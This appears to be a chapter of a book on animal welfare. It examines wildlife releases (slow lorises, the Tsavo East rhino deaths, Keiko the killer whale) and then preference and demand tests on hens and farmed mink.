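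Surveying a site for resident animals helps, but it deals with only one danger. *Survival of reintroduced pygmy slow loris Nycticebus pygmaeus in South Vietnam* (Kenyon, Streicher and colleagues, 2014) describes the release of 13 confiscated lorises of a smaller species. Before some of the releases, the team walked through the forest at night with red-filtered torches, looking for light reflected from lorises' eyes. They found no lorises at one site and few at another, and could not get permission to survey the third. Five of the 13 released lorises still died, four of them killed by predators. The team took one back into captivity because its condition had deteriorated, and three lost their tracking collars within two weeks. The other four, all given a soft release in the wet season, were in good condition when last tracked. Kenyon and colleagues recommend releasing lorises this way.

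Nekaris argues that if a rescued loris cannot survive in the wild, or creates conflict for the wild lorises already there, it may be better not to return it.

### Eleven rhinos in Tsavo East

Kenya's black rhino population fell from about 20,000 in the 1970s to about 400 in the 1980s after years of poaching, member of parliament Hassan Hulufo told the National Assembly. By the 2010s the population was slowly growing again, and the country was short of safe places to put the rhinos. Tsavo East National Park looked attractive because it is vast, has a river and once held some 2,000 black rhinos, according to Save the Rhino's *All rhinos translocated to Tsavo East National Park have died* (2018).

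An earlier attempt to return rhinos to the park without fencing them in had failed, apparently because of poachers. This time the Kenya Wildlife Service (KWS), the government agency in charge, built a fenced sanctuary. The planners first hoped that large pans dug in the ground would collect enough rain for the animals, but later decided that the sanctuary would need boreholes. It was far from the river, so the rhinos inside the fence would depend on whatever water the boreholes supplied.

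The tourism and wildlife minister, Najib Balala, launched the move on 26 June 2018 with the conservation organisation WWF, which had donated a million dollars. KWS planned to take 14 rhinos from parks in Nairobi and Nakuru, where they were used to fresh water. By 13 July, eight of the 11 rhinos it had moved were dead, and the ministry suspended the operation. Two more died of the same causes. The last of the 11, a weakened male called Jack, died after a lion attacked him.

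The government's inquiry team attributed the deaths to "multiple stress syndrome" made worse by salt poisoning, with dehydration, starvation, bacterial infection and stomach ulcers as complications. It also found clear negligence, including poor communication between the officers responsible for studying the site beforehand. A separate inquiry by the Kenya Veterinary Board blamed the borehole water.

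The body needs water to get rid of excess salt, so an animal that drinks very salty water becomes more dehydrated, gets thirstier and drinks more of it. Benson Kibore, the head of a Kenyan vets' union, told the news agency AFP (2018) that drinking the salty water drew water out of the rhinos' tissues and thickened their blood. The rhinos' normal response to thirst therefore helped to kill them, and anyone watching could easily have taken their drinking as a sign that the water suited them. Kibore also said that other wildlife would not go near the borehole water and that it had corroded a metal grill.

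The journey probably did harm too. Save the Rhino judged from press photographs that the crates were too large and that the rhinos had travelled for six hours without blindfolds or earmuffs. It understood that two died during or just after the move, before salt was likely to be the main problem. The plan was to keep each rhino in a holding pen, usually for three to ten days, to check that it was adapting. When one animal would not get up, staff reportedly released them all at once, which ended the observation period just as there was a sign of trouble.

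### The warnings

KWS was experienced at moving rhinos. According to The Star's *Balala suspends rhino transfers after eight die of salt poisoning* (2018), it had moved 149 between 2005 and 2017 and lost eight, or about 5 per cent. That record was good evidence that its staff could catch and transport a rhino, but it could not tell them whether this particular site was fit to live in. On that question, they had plenty of other evidence:

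- In 2016, during a severe drought, the KWS board learned at a few days' notice that KWS and WWF were planning a ceremony to launch the move. A former board member, Brian Heath, says that the board refused. He and Nehemiah Rotich, a former KWS chairman, say that the board blocked the move several times because of the salty water and the lack of vegetation.
- In May 2017, KWS officials met WWF's chief rhino expert, Martin Mulama. The first minutes of the meeting recorded no concerns. After some of those present complained, a second version included the warning that "the prevailing habitat could not allow any translocation to take place".
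- In October 2017, the board approved the move on condition that the site improved.
- Between February and May 2018, KWS scientists tested the water 15 times. On some dates it was more than three times as salty as the recommended maximum for livestock, and the scientists noted a possible risk to rhinos that had never drunk saline water, as Nation's *KWS report* (2018) shows.
- In April 2018, the board's term ended. The minister had not appointed a new one when the move began ten weeks later.

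*Massive negligence led to death of 10 black rhinos* (Ouko, 2018) summarises the Veterinary Board's findings on why the tests made no difference. KWS tested the water late in the project, and the results did not reach its management or the veterinary department that was planning the move. The environmental impact assessment dated from 2011. Frequent changes in the agency's leadership had left its departments working in isolation. Kibore says the vets still did not have the results when the first rhino fell ill, and lost time looking for other causes such as snakebite.

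The warnings continued after the move had started. People Daily reports that an official in the Tsavo area warned that one rhino had died and another looked unwell, but that the transfers carried on.

### Who was responsible

Balala told AFP that his invitation to the launch was "purely ceremonial" and that he had not known about the water or the board's objections. He said the board should have cancelled the project if it was so unhappy with the site. This is a weak defence, since the board had refused repeatedly and its eventual approval was conditional. By the time of the move, there was no board to cancel it. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2019 that the minister should take overall responsibility, because he had delayed appointing a new board and his ministry was in charge of KWS in the meantime.

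Heath and Rotich accused WWF of pushing hard for the move. Mulama denied this, saying that WWF had not known of any problems with the sanctuary and that KWS had regularly assured WWF it was safe. He attended the May 2017 meeting, so his account is hard to accept in full, though WWF may have believed that KWS had since fixed the problems. In a statement reported by Africa Geographic, WWF-Kenya acknowledged "grave mistakes" in the operation and promised to review its processes as a donor.

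The parliamentary committee went further and found that the move was meant to generate good publicity and help WWF obtain 25 million euros from Germany, according to Nation's *How black rhinos died as Balala staff chased WWF deal*. South China Morning Post's *WWF rejects Kenya’s claim that it played a hand in the death* (2019) reports that WWF rejected the committee's finding that it had pushed for the move to happen quickly. WWF's motives remain in dispute, but a public launch with a minister and a major donor would have made the move awkward to postpone, even if everyone involved wanted the best for the rhinos.

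The inquiries also disagreed about the staff. Balala suspended several KWS officials, including senior vets, after the government's inquiry. The Veterinary Board cleared the vets of professional negligence, but the parliamentary committee wanted the police to investigate the head of veterinary services and the head of ecological monitoring, who it said had withheld the water results. Hulufo, speaking for the committee, said KWS had also put a marine ecologist in charge of ecosystems on land. But all three inquiries found that KWS had water results before the move and failed to use them properly.

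### Missing measurements and ignored ones

The people who chose the site in Lawachara had not established whether it had room for more lorises, and a survey might have shown that it did not. In Tsavo East, KWS had already measured the salt 15 times, so another test would have achieved little. The rhinos needed someone with both the results and the authority to stop the move. The board had filled that role for years, but its objections no longer had any effect once its term ended. A rule that no animal may travel until a named person confirms in writing that the conditions are met would have worked better, because the move could not then have gone ahead while the post was empty.

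Nobody tracked the lorises released in Lawachara in earlier years. Some may well have died in the same way, but without tracking, each release could look like a success, and people kept using the site. In Kenya, by contrast, people discovered the deaths quickly, and the three rhinos still waiting to travel stayed where they were.

The length of tracking also matters. Kenyon and colleagues followed their lorises for at most 73 days. Anu was still alive on day 73 in Lawachara, so a study that ended then would have counted him as a survivor.

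Tracking can be expensive and hard on the animal. Orangutans don't usually get radio implants, because these require surgery and recovery in a medical facility. *Outcomes of orangutan wild-to-wild translocations reveal conservation and welfare risks* (2025) reports that people who move wild orangutans in Indonesia follow them for a week at most, if at all. The only survival data came from one group of 21 orangutans, of which observers saw 14 at least once in ten monthly surveys. Nobody recorded how long after release these 14 were seen, and the overall survival rate of the wild orangutans moved since 2005 is unknown.

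## Keiko, a captive killer whale released into the sea

The team that released Keiko, the killer whale from the 1993 film *Free Willy*, had far more money and equipment than most people who release a rescued animal. According to the documentary maker Retro Report, it had nearly 20 staff, several boats and eventually a helicopter. The team spent years preparing him and found him again after he left, but he never became part of a group of wild whales. He swam to Norway, where he surprised fishermen by following them.

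### From Iceland to Mexico City and back

Johnson (2023) writes in *An NFL team owner and animal rights groups teamed up* that Keiko was about two when whale catchers took him from the sea in 1979. He lived in Iceland and Canada until a theme park in Mexico City bought him in 1985 and put him in a tank of tap water mixed with salt. He spent much of his captivity without other killer whales. In Mexico City he swam in circles, his dorsal fin drooped and a virus gave him skin lesions. His trainer Jeff Foster told Retro Report that Keiko could not hold his breath for two minutes.

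In the film, a boy helps a captive whale escape. When the press reported that the real whale was still in a small tank, children held car washes to raise money for him, and the cellphone billionaire Craig McCaw gave millions. The campaign built a $7.3 million tank at an aquarium in Oregon and moved Keiko there in 1996. He gained about 450 kilograms in the first year. Trainers taught him to hold his breath longer, swim more and catch fish.

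In 1998 a US Air Force plane flew Keiko to Iceland, where he lived in a pen in a sheltered bay. Trainers fired fish around the pen with a slingshot to teach him to hunt, and later escorted him on swims in the open sea. The team also looked for his family by comparing his skin samples and calls with those of wild whales, but did not find them.

McCaw lost much of his fortune in the dot-com crash, and early in 2002 the Humane Society of the United States took over with a much smaller budget. It adopted what its scientist Naomi Rose called a "tough love" protocol. When Keiko was among wild whales, staff were not to talk to him or look him in the eye, and if he came to the boat they turned their backs or went below. Foster, who thought this would endanger Keiko's health, left the project.

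That summer the team led Keiko to wild whales again. He was near a group when the tracking boat went back to shore, and when it returned he was gone. He swam almost 1,600 km, alone or nearly so, and on 1 September he appeared off the Norwegian village of Halsa, where thousands of people came to see him. His keepers joined him there. He was living in an inlet, in a pen he could leave whenever he liked, when he died in December 2003, apparently of pneumonia, at about 27.

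### Whether he lived as a wild whale

Malene Simon of the Greenland Institute of Natural Resources and several of Keiko's former keepers published the main scientific account, *From captivity to the wild and back*, in 2009. They used the keepers' logs of his behaviour and satellite-tag data on his travels and dives, and compared him with the wild whales around him.

By that standard he did badly. He approached the wild groups but mostly kept some distance from them. He dived much less than wild killer whales, which have to dive to reach most of their prey. The team sampled his stomach contents twice while he was among wild whales and found no food either time. Live Science's *Why 'Willy' Could Never Be Free* adds that he twice spent several weeks at sea on his own.

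The main evidence on the other side is that Keiko was healthy when he reached Norway, although nobody had fed him on the way. A whale that had eaten nothing since Iceland would probably have lost weight, so he may have caught fish during the crossing.

These data are not enough to determine whether he could feed himself. His stomach was empty on two occasions, but this shows only that he had not eaten recently, and the tag recorded how deep he dived, not whether he ate. Keiko was also well fed before he left, so he may have lived partly on his fat. Even if he did catch fish for a few weeks in late summer, that would be weak evidence that he could have survived a winter.

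The distance Keiko kept from the wild groups is just as hard to interpret. He may have been afraid of the wild whales, they may not have accepted him, or he may not have known how to behave among them. Killer whales live in close family groups, and none of the groups he met was known to be his. If the team had found his mother, he might have behaved differently.

### A failed release or five good years

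Simon and colleagues concluded that Keiko had been a poor candidate for release because he was captured very young, spent many years in captivity, went a long time without other killer whales and formed strong bonds with humans. They warned that freeing a long-term captive may appeal to people even when it endangers the animal's survival and wellbeing. Foster told Retro Report that the campaigners wanted Keiko released "at all costs" and that "the cause got in the way of doing the right thing".

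Rose agrees that Keiko's return to the wild was "a complete failure", but still thinks the project can count as a success. He lived for five years in Iceland and Norway, and she is sure he would not have lived that long in Mexico City and doubts he would have in Oregon. OrcaLab's *Keiko’s incredible journey ends* (2003) is similarly sympathetic, describing how he regained his health in cold sea water and later made extensive contact with wild whales.

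Both sides can be right, because they are judging different decisions. Rose's argument is a good defence of taking Keiko out of Mexico City. Dave Phillips, who led the campaign with her, recalls a vet giving Keiko about three months to live if he stayed. That forecast may have been too gloomy, since Keiko was still there more than two years after the film came out, but his weight gain in Oregon leaves little doubt that the move helped him. It is much harder to show that he benefited from the final step, when his keepers stopped keeping him company to make him independent.

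The writer Susan Orlean visited the project in Iceland and asked why Keiko could not stay in his pen there. He was no longer in a tank, and nobody would have to push him into a life he might never understand. This looks like the best option for him, but it cost more than $3.5 million a year, and the main donor's money had run out. A successful release would have ended the expense, while in a pen he might have needed feeding for decades.

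The campaigners also wanted a full release for a reason that had little to do with Keiko himself. Phillips thought that if Keiko could go back to the wild, almost any captive killer whale could. A whale living contentedly in a pen would not have set that precedent. Rose says Keiko was "not the best candidate" but "the only candidate", since no other captive whale had a film to raise money for it. That explains why people chose him, but it doesn't suggest that release would be good for him.

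### What his return to people shows

Live Science reported that Keiko "ultimately chose to return to human care", perhaps because he liked frozen fish and human company. He went to people when nothing forced him to, and he stayed near them for 15 months although he was free to swim out to sea. On a desire theory of welfare, this is evidence that he was better off near people than alone at sea.

It is weaker evidence that he preferred people to whales. He would have shown a settled preference if he had sought out people even when he could feed himself and a group of whales would accept him, but he probably never had that choice. Foster remembers that when Keiko first heard wild whales after 20 years, he was curious and wanted to play, which suggests he had some interest in them.

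His behaviour may instead have been a habit. People had fed him and kept him company since he was about two, and the tough-love protocol was based on the assumption that he would turn to whales if people stopped responding. The protocol was a crude test of the habit explanation, and the result was discouraging, because he sought people out again as soon as he reached Norway. But a few weeks may be too short to break a habit of more than 20 years.

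The best explanation for Keiko's preference for people is that he had no alternative he could use. The sea was open to him, but he had no family there, had learned little about hunting and may not have shared the calls of the whales he met. Only people reliably welcomed him. If so, his was an adaptive preference, like the monk's choice to stay in the monastery. But he still preferred human company, and ignoring him at the boat took it away before he had found any other.

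### Judging an individual by its species

The case for releasing Keiko began with the fact that wild killer whales live in the open ocean, can travel around 160 km a day and stay with their families, none of which is possible in a tank. This suggests that the ocean is good for whales that grew up there, but not that a captive whale would be better off in it. A young killer whale learns to hunt from its group, and Keiko lost his group before he could learn much. He therefore lacked the knowledge and relationships that make the ocean a good place for a killer whale to live.

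People who move slow lorises from gardens to deep forest make a similar mistake.

General knowledge of killer whales was still enough to predict correctly that Keiko would do better in a larger tank of cold sea water than in warm, artificially salted tap water. It was a much poorer guide to whether he could find food or live among unfamiliar whales, because those abilities depend on what a particular animal has learned. A rescuer who knows only the species can therefore be fairly confident about the water and space an animal needs, but has to test whether that animal can feed itself and live among unfamiliar animals.

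The plan for Lolita, another captive killer whale, took account of this. Captors took her from Puget Sound in 1970, when she was four, and she spent more than 50 years in a tank at the Miami Seaquarium. In 2023 her supporters announced that they would move her to a netted area of sea near her birthplace and care for her there around the clock. Charles Vinick, who had helped to manage Keiko's return, told Johnson that the first aim was to give her the best life they could, and that whether she ever rejoined her family was "something we have to rely on Lolita to show us". Simon doubted that she would learn to hunt after being hand-fed for so long, though unlike Keiko she had a known family. Lolita died in Miami that August, before the move.

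Judging each animal individually also has a danger, because the facts may come from someone with an interest in the answer. In 2010 people captured a young killer whale called Morgan in Dutch waters. EHN's *Wikie and Keijo* (2026), an essay by the environmental writer Teja Šosterič, describes how Morgan went to Loro Parque, a zoo in Tenerife where killer whales perform, because experts presumed that she had lost her hearing and could not be released. The Free Morgan Foundation says that the reports of deafness are false and that the zoo wanted her for profit. Hearing loss would be a very good reason to keep a whale that relies on sound, so someone who does not gain from keeping her needs to confirm it.

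### Seaside sanctuaries since Keiko

A seaside sanctuary is an area of sea enclosed by nets, where captive whales have more space and people still feed and treat them. Orlean suggested something close to this for Keiko. In August 2020 two belugas, Little White and Little Grey, moved into a care pool at a sanctuary in the same Icelandic bay that had held his pen, according to SEA LIFE Trust's *Little White and Little Grey are in their new sanctuary home!* (2020). They later went back indoors. SEA LIFE Trust's *An update on Little White and Little Grey* reports that the trust postponed their return in 2022 because a contractor's boat had sunk in the bay and leaked fuel. In July 2026 the trust postponed the move again, until after the summer, because it judged that going ahead would not be in the whales' best interests, according to its *Putting Animal Welfare First* (2026). By postponing a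 move when the site isn't ready, the trust is doing what the Kenyan authorities failed to do for the rhinos, though donors may find the delays frustrating.

The Whale Sanctuary Project, which Vinick runs, is building a sanctuary in Nova Scotia. In August 2026 the project signed a 20-year lease on 83 hectares of land and coastal waters, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Nova Scotia Crown lease signed for seaside whale refuge* (2026). Global News' *Whale sanctuary project secures 20-year Nova Scotia lease despite ongoing opposition* (2026) reports that some residents and animal-rights advocates oppose it. By October workers were rebuilding the wharf, but the project still had to raise $6.1 million for the perimeter net and a pen for new arrivals (Whale Sanctuary Project's *Construction Work Begins at the Whale Sanctuary*, 2026).

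That is too late for Wikie and her son Keijo, the whales who seemed likely to go there first. Both were born at Marineland Antibes, a French marine park that closed in January 2025, and have never lived anywhere else. The French government chose the Nova Scotia site for them in December 2025 but had switched to Loro Parque by May 2026. According to Gaston's *A cruelty ban without an exit plan* (2026), the minister justified the switch by saying that experts had found the pools unstable and that no sanctuary could take the whales in time. In August, elDiario.es' *Traslado inminente de las dos orcas de Marineland a Loro Parque* (2026) described the transfer as imminent, despite unfavourable reports from Spain's scientific authority. On 24 November the whales were still in Antibes.

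Animal-protection groups had opposed moving the Antibes whales to other marine parks. In January 2024 one group, One Voice, obtained a court order that kept the whales at Antibes while an independent expert assessed their health and living conditions. About two months later Wikie's brother Inouk died there after swallowing a piece of metal. The assessment was a reasonable request, and nobody knows whether Inouk would have lived longer elsewhere. But Gaston argues that the dispute over the best destination prolonged the animals' stay in a deteriorating park, and she thinks Loro Parque may now be the least harmful option, although it is not a sanctuary.

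Moving whales quickly to existing aquariums carries risks too. By October 2026, five of the 30 belugas rescued from a different Marineland, in Canada, had died, according to blooloop's *Five of 30 beluga whales rescued from Marineland have died* (2026). Without a comparable group that stayed behind, that figure cannot show whether the move increased or reduced deaths.

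## Hens choosing between cage floors

Keiko's return to people was hard to interpret because he had so few options, and nobody could change them to see what else he might choose. Researchers can change the options for hens, for instance by joining two cages and recording how long a hen spends in each. This is a preference test, an experiment that offers an animal two or more options and records which it takes. The first one meant to settle a question of farm animal welfare, in 1973, was about the floors of hens' cages.

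### The committee's advice and the hens' choice

In the 1960s the British government asked a Technical Committee (1965), usually called the Brambell Committee after its chairman, to look into the welfare of intensively farmed animals, including hens in small wire "battery" cages. The committee thought many cage floors were unsatisfactory and was especially critical of "chicken wire", a thin netting with hexagonal holes. Fraser and Matthews (1997), in *Preference and Motivation Testing*, quote its objection that "the bird's foot is not well adapted to grip" this wire. The committee recommended a heavier, rectangular metal mesh instead.

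The objection was about the hen's anatomy, not the look of the wire, but it was still a human guess about what suits a hen's foot. In *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology* (1967), Brambell defended such judgements. He said people judge an animal's suffering by analogy with their own, using its cries, behaviour and health, much as they judge another person's. He was angry with those who wanted scientific proof of suffering before any farm had to change, and pointed out that parents don't measure a child's suffering before they act. This is a good argument about pain or fright, which look similar in many species, but it helps less with flooring, because people have no experience of how wire feels to a hen's foot. Brambell also wanted much more research on animal behaviour.

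Hughes and Black (1973) tested the committee's advice on hens. They compared flooring materials in pairs by housing the birds in cages with two sections, each with a different floor, and recording how much time the hens spent on each. The hens had no strong likes or dislikes, but overall they preferred the fine hexagonal wire that the committee had condemned.

The hens' choices are stronger evidence against the committee's advice than for chicken wire. If the wire had hurt their feet and the other floors had not, the hens could have walked off it, but they didn't. They may still have had little preference between the floors, and the time a hen spends on a floor doesn't show what she likes about it. Farmer and Christison addressed this second problem in pigs by measuring the grip, heat loss and roughness of many floors and comparing these with the pigs' choices. Weaned pigs tended to choose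 floors with good grip, while very young piglets chose floors that kept them warm.

Gripping may matter less to hens than people assume. Nicol (2023), in *The Gordon Memorial Lecture*, describes an experiment in which hens chose to roost on a high grid rather than a low perch, even though their feet could wrap around the perch and couldn't grip the grid in the same way.

Well-meaning experts made a more serious mistake with sheep. Some vets claimed that immobilising sheep with a pulsed electric current made restraint less distressing. Rushen trained sheep to go along a runway to a pen, where he restrained some with the current and some without. Over repeated trials, the sheep that received the current became harder to move along the runway than the others.

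### How a preference test works

A simple test of two floors has five steps:

1. The researcher chooses options that differ only in the floor. If one cage is also bigger or brighter, the hen may be choosing size or light.
2. The hen spends time on both floors, so that it knows what it is choosing between.
3. The hen then moves freely between them, or chooses repeatedly at the fork of a T-shaped maze that leads to one or the other.
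4. The researcher swaps the floors and repeats the test.
5. The researcher compares the results with those expected from an indifferent hen, which would divide its time or choices about equally.

Swapping the positions of the floors matters because animals also have favourite places. In *Dichotomy in choice of nest characteristics by caged laying hens*, experimenters gave 24 hens a choice of nest floors and swapped the nests three times. Some hens chose by floor and others by position. Without the swaps, a hen that always laid in the left-hand corner would have seemed to prefer whatever floor was there.

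Such a test is useful only if hens have stable preferences. Nicol's group checked this by giving individual hens repeated choices between pairs of environments with different places to forage, perch and nest. The hens differed from each other, but each was likely to pick its favourite of a pair at least five times out of six. A hen choosing at random would favour one environment or the other that consistently about 22 per cent of the time, so a single consistent hen would prove little, but most of the hens were consistent.

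The hens' choices also tended to be transitive, which means that a hen that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Random preferences among three options are transitive three times in four, but the hens' choices were transitive significantly more often. This suggests that the hens judged the environments by some common standard.

Most choice tests also assume that preferences do not depend on which other options are available, as Bateson points out in *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests* (2004). Consistent choices between pairs do not establish this, because a third option might change how a hen ranks the first two. Strictly, a preference test shows only how the tested animals ranked the available options at the time.

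### Familiar and unfamiliar options

Marian Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, used preference tests to ask a broader question than Hughes and Black had. She first gave hens 12 hours of free access to both a battery cage and a larger indoor pen with wood shavings on the floor, and was surprised that they showed no preference. She suggested that the hens may not have seen the pen as different enough from the cage.

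She then used a T-maze in which one arm led to five minutes in a battery cage and the other to five minutes in an outdoor run. Hens that lived in cages tended to choose the cage at first, but they preferred the run after only a few minutes' experience of it. Hens that had been living outside preferred the run very strongly.

The caged hens chose the cage in the first few trials, but like the monk who decided to stay in the monastery, they knew little else. Ending the experiment there would have led to the conclusion that caged hens like cages. Their later choices are the best evidence in the experiment because they went against what was familiar. The outdoor hens showed a stronger preference, but it is less informative because they may have liked the run partly out of familiarity.

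Some animals need much longer to adjust. When Phillips and colleagues let sows choose between floors for three weeks, the sows strongly preferred concrete at first because it was familiar. The preference faded as they got used to the metal and plastic floors.

The story that helped to inspire preference testing has a similar problem. In an appendix to the Brambell report, the animal behaviour researcher W. H. Thorpe described African buffalo that were caught in 1964, kept in pens and then released in Nairobi National Park. Towards nightfall the buffalo came back and tried to get into the paddocks, and one tried to walk through the French windows of the park director's office. Thorpe argued that because the buffalo had experienced both ways of life, it was legitimate to "ask" them which they preferred. But they had never lived in this park, which smelled of lions. They may have preferred a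 familiar pen to a strange and dangerous place without preferring captivity to the wild.

### Time of day and current activity

Fraser first used a simple experiment to test whether pigs prefer straw or bare concrete, and the results were very inconsistent. Later work explained why. Pigs are strongly attracted to straw when foraging but hardly care about it when using a feeder or drinker. They like to lie on it when the air is cool and avoid it when the air is warm. Sows want it much more just before they give birth, when they would normally build a nest. An average over these situations would poorly predict what any particular pig wants.

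Short tests can miss such changes. Van den Broek and colleagues tracked gerbils for 48 hours in connected compartments of different brightness. The gerbils clearly preferred dim light for sleeping but not at other times.

Adding up the hours hens spend in each part of a cage can also hide something that matters a great deal for a short time. According to LayWel, a European research project on laying hens, hens will work hard to reach an enclosed nest in the 40 minutes or so before they lay an egg. That is less than 3 per cent of a day, so a ranking by time spent could put the nest last.

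### The better of two poor options

In *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (1978), Dawkins offered hens cages that differed in size and floor. They preferred a large barren cage to a small one, and a grass floor to a wire one. When they had to choose between a small cage with grass and a larger one with wire, they chose the small one.

If Dawkins had offered only the two barren cages, the hens would have chosen the larger one, and a farmer might have taken that as approval of the cage. Their choice of grass shows how much that test would have left out. Similarly, Hughes and Black's hens slightly preferred hexagonal wire to the other cage floors, but hens prefer grass or litter (loose material such as wood shavings) to bare wire when they have the choice. Dawkins's hens accepted a small cage to get grass, but that does not mean the cage was big enough.

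Lagadic and Faure (1987), in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, found the opposite order of priorities, with hens giving litter a low priority compared with extra space. The task may explain the disagreement, because their hens had to peck a key to work a motorised barrier that enlarged the cage, and hens naturally peck to get food, not more room. Hens may still want something they won't peck a key for. In *Reinforcing properties of access to litter in hens*, Dawkins and Beardsley (1986) found that hens strongly preferred litter when they could walk to it, but would not peck a key for it. The hens did learn to break a light beam to reach litter, though only after many trials.

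The shape of the apparatus can reverse the result of a preference test. Baxter found that sows about to give birth tended to choose the narrowest of three stalls, while Phillips and colleagues found that they strongly preferred the widest. Baxter's stalls had solid side walls, so the narrow one gave more cover, and open ends, so a sow could walk straight through. In the Phillips experiment, she had to back out. Fraser and Matthews therefore recommend repeating a preference test with somewhat different equipment before trusting the result.

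### Short-term attraction and long-term health

Some farmers use trap-nests, which shut behind a hen when she enters to lay. She may then wait several hours without food, water or company until someone lets her out. Hens keep using these nests, but the poultry researcher Ian Duncan argued that this doesn't show they accept being trapped. A hen about to lay wants a nest, and she may not weigh that against being shut in for hours afterwards.

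Hens have some foresight. In an experiment that Nicol describes, they generally chose 22 seconds of food after a six-second delay over three seconds of food after a two-second delay. But waiting four more seconds for a much larger meal takes far less foresight than planning several hours ahead.

Animals can also be unable to detect a danger. Many fish avoid water polluted with copper, but they generally fail to avoid phenol or selenium, even at levels that seriously harm or kill them. Rats quickly learn to avoid poisoned food by its flavour, but not by its colour or the size of the pellets, although they can presumably see both.

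The hens' liking for height can also lead to injury. A survey that Nicol cites found fractures of the keel, the ridge of the breastbone, in over 80 per cent of hens in multi-tier housing, against 36 per cent in cages furnished with perches and nests. Hens in open housing collide with the structures around them. Removing the height may not be the best response. In a study of 12 commercial flocks, 52 per cent of the hens raised with ramps later had fractures, compared with 65 per cent of those raised without them. A more recent analysis of 49 studies found that multi-tier farms now have fewer fractures than many farms with furnished cages.

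### From a preference to a judgement about welfare

Fraser and Matthews set three requirements for drawing conclusions about welfare from an animal's choices:

- The experiment must capture the animal's real preferences, including how they vary with experience, surroundings and activity.
- The researcher must find out how strong the preference is, for example by making the animal work for what it wants.
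- The choice must be within the animal's senses, understanding and emotional capacities, and must not require it to weigh short-term benefits against long-term ones.

Hughes and Black's experiment partly met the first requirement, because the hens could move freely between the floors. On the second, the preference appears to have been weak. Preference tests are good at detecting weak preferences because each animal faces both options at almost the same time and place, which removes much of the usual random variation. A statistically reliable preference can therefore be too small to matter much to the animal. As for the third, a hen can probably feel whether a floor is uncomfortable now, but not whether it will damage her feet over a year, so someone also has to examine the feet.

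In *The role of behaviour in the assessment of poultry welfare* (1999), Dawkins treats physical health as the basis of good welfare and contentment as the most important addition to it. She thinks the birds' own choices are the most reliable evidence of contentment. Nicol's group found some support for this. Hens' preferences were associated with calmer behaviour, more preening and lower physiological stress, but not strongly with how optimistic the hens seemed in tests of their expectations, which some researchers also use to measure animal emotion.

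Hughes and Black's result could not show whether cages were good for hens, because every floor they offered was in a cage. Nicol bases her case against the battery cage on several kinds of evidence. Hens tended to choose larger areas when they could. They also moved far more than usual when she released them after one or two months of confinement, which suggests that the urge to stretch and flap had been building up. The European Union banned conventional battery cages from the start of 2012, but still allowed larger cages with perches and nest boxes.

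The popular belief that free-range hens are better off also deserves checking. In one study, 74 per cent of consumers said they favoured free-range eggs because the hens were happier, and 69 per cent because they were healthier. Nicol believes hens are often better off in cage-free houses with verandas, which give them fresh air and daylight without exposing them to predators, rain and mud. Researchers could test part of this by letting hens choose between a veranda and a field, but Nicol is also considering bird flu, a risk that hens cannot take into account when they choose.

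## Mink paying for access to swimming water

A preference test ranks a hen's options, but a farmer deciding whether to pay for a better floor also needs to know how much the difference matters to the hen. In 1983 Marian Dawkins suggested measuring this with a method adapted from economics. The experimenter makes an animal work for what it wants and then makes the work harder.

Patterson-Kane, Pittman and Pajor (2008), in *Operant animal welfare*, review the experiments that followed. In one, Bubier gave hens access to cages that held different resources, then narrowed the entrances. The hens spent less time on grass and near other hens, but as much time as before with food, a nest, a perch or woodchips. Measuring only how long the hens spent with each resource could not have shown which ones they would give up. In another experiment, hens worked as hard for a nest box as they did for food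 after 20 hours without eating.

The best-known use of the method concerns American mink, which farmers keep in wire cages for their fur. Wild mink live beside water and catch some of their prey in it, but a standard farm cage has only a drinking nipple or cup. Critics of fur farming argued from the way wild mink live that such a cage must frustrate the animals. The industry pointed out that farmed mink are healthy, grow well and breed well, but neither side had measured what the mink wanted.

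### How a demand test works

A consumer demand test raises the effort an animal must pay for a resource and records how much it still obtains. The price may be presses of a lever, pecks at a key or a weight on a door. Economists summarise the response as the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount obtained for each one per cent change in price. When the price changes a lot, researchers usually work with logarithms:

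elasticity = ln(new amount ÷ old amount) ÷ ln(new price ÷ old price)

In an invented example, a hen has to peck a key ten times for each unit of food or litter, and the experimenter then doubles the requirement to twenty pecks. She now takes 95 units of food, down from 100, and 25 units of litter, down from 50.

- For food, the elasticity is ln(0.95) ÷ ln(2), or about −0.07.
- For litter, it is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(2), which is −1.

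When each unit takes twice as many pecks to get, the hen increases her work for food from 1,000 pecks to 1,900 and so gets almost as much as before. For litter she still makes 500 pecks and accepts half as much. Economists call demand inelastic when the elasticity lies between 0 and −1, and some animal researchers treat resources in that range as necessities and the rest as luxuries. But −1 is only the point at which total effort stops rising as each unit takes more work to get, and nothing about an animal's welfare changes there.

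Besides elasticity, researchers measure the highest price an animal will pay (the reservation price) and the total effort it makes. A fourth measure, consumer surplus, is the area under a graph of the amount obtained against the price.

These measures can rank the same resources differently. Suppose a mink visits some toys 100 times when the door is light, 40 times when it is twice as heavy and never when it is four times as heavy. It visits a nest five times at every weight. If opening the light door takes one unit of effort, the mink uses 180 units to reach the toys and only 35 to reach the nest. The toys therefore rank higher by total effort, but the nest ranks higher by elasticity and by the heaviest door the mink will open. Most people would guess that the mink needs the nest more, but that guess relies on a judgement about which measure to trust, which the mink's behaviour alone cannot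 settle.

### What the mink paid for

For *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001), Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough housed eight male and eight female farm-raised mink one by one in standard farm cages with food, drinking water and a nest box. Each cage led to seven compartments of similar size. According to the paper's manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, these gave access to:

- a pool measuring 1.5 by 0.5 metres, with water 20 centimetres deep;
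- a raised platform at the top of a two-metre wire tunnel;
- novel objects, such as packaging or traffic cones, which the researchers changed every day;
- a second nest site, made of hay in a wire box;
- toys to chew and push around, such as tennis balls;
- a plastic tunnel;
- nothing at all, to find out how much the mink valued extra space.

A mink had to push through a one-way door to enter a compartment. The researchers loaded the doors with weights from zero to 1.25 kg and kept each weight in place for seven days. The mink lived in the apparatus throughout, so they could not wait for free access elsewhere.

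The pool ranked first on all four measures. The mink spent the most total effort on it and accepted the highest maximum effort to reach it. It also had the greatest consumer surplus and the least elastic demand. Because the measures agreed, the result did not depend on which one was used. More than seventy generations of captive breeding had not removed the mink's interest in water.

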